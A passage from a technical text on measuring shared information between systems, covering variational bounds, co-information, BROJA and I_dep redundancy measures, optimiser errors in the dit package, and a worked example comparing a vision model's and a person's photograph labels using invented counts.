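This is a *variational* bound, meaning that training searches a family of predictors for the tightest one. The bound does not carry over to the co-information, which subtracts one such estimate from the sum of two others. In the independent-errors case, suppose the separate classifiers recover all 0.531 bits, but the joint classifier recovers only 0.65 of the 0.742 bits. The estimated co-information is then 0.412 bits instead of 0.320, so a poorly trained joint classifier makes two systems look more alike.

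Accuracy gives a rougher estimate. If the best possible decoder of a system's responses is right on 75% of a balanced set, the system carries between 0.189 and 0.5 bits. The networks in the different-inputs case are at the upper end, because their responses determine the answer for half of the examples and give no information about it for the rest.

The bounds also raise the question of what counts as information that a system has, because mutual information does not distinguish between a concept that a simple readout can extract and one that would take another large network to recover. A noise-free network that gives every photograph its own pattern of activations technically carries all the information about every concept that the photograph determines, even if the network is untrained. By the result on perfect decoding, any two such networks would share all of those concepts completely.

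One remedy is to restrict the readout, as Almudévar and Ortega do with usable information. The admissible range still makes sense if the joint readout can ignore either system, since its score then cannot be lower than either separate score. Results about garbling no longer apply automatically, because processing can increase usable information. A simpler remedy is to use each probe's predicted label as the source. All the redundancy measures are then easy to calculate, and the claim becomes one about what the probes extract.

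The calculation can also fail. Van Santen and colleagues checked the BROJA optimiser in the software package *dit* against an exact method on three groups of random distributions. The optimiser stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the optimum in 24%, 26% and 65% of the distributions in the three groups, respectively. The largest error was 0.21 bits, as wide as the whole range in the independent-errors case. In 10% to 24% of distributions, the result was below the co-information, which is impossible for BROJA. Checking that a result is inside the admissible range catches this last kind of error. Riedl and Rosas also suggest first running the software on small examples with known atoms.

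### A report for one model and one person

Suppose a vision model and a person label the same 1,000 photographs, half of which show animals. The counts below are invented and split evenly between photographs with animals and photographs without them.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 830 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 50 | 30 |

The target is the correct label, "animal" or "no animal", which has 1 bit of entropy on these photographs. The sources are the model's label and the person's key press. The results apply to this set of photographs and do not describe the model's activations or the person's reasons.

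The model carries 0.598 bits of Shannon information about the label, the person carries 0.471 and the pair together carries 0.681. The co-information is 0.388 bits, with a standard error of 0.025. With only two levels per variable, the bias is less than 0.001 bits.

The two share between 0.388 and 0.471 bits under every non-negative measure, so the choice among them can change the result by at most 0.083 bits.

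Redundancy is 0.388 bits under I_dep and 0.471 bits under BROJA. BROJA gives the person no unique information, because randomly flipping some of the model's labels would reproduce the person's accuracy. I_dep gives the person 0.083 bits of unique information. Both measures give the model 0.127 bits more unique information than the person.

The person labelled the photographs a second time, with the same accuracy, and gave the same answer for 90% of them. If the changes are random slips that are equally likely on every photograph, the person's underlying answers are wrong about 7.5% of the time and carry 0.615 bits. That is slightly more than the model carries, so the model's advantage in the recorded data is not evidence that it grasps the concept better.

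The model and the person are both wrong on 30 photographs, compared with an expected 9.6 if their errors were independent. A chi-squared test rejects independence (χ² = 53.5, one degree of freedom). Their error consistency, κ, is 0.23. Given their accuracies, κ could not exceed 0.78, and between the person's two sessions it is only 0.53. Some of the same photographs are therefore difficult for both the model and the person, but their errors agree much less than the person's do from one session to the next.
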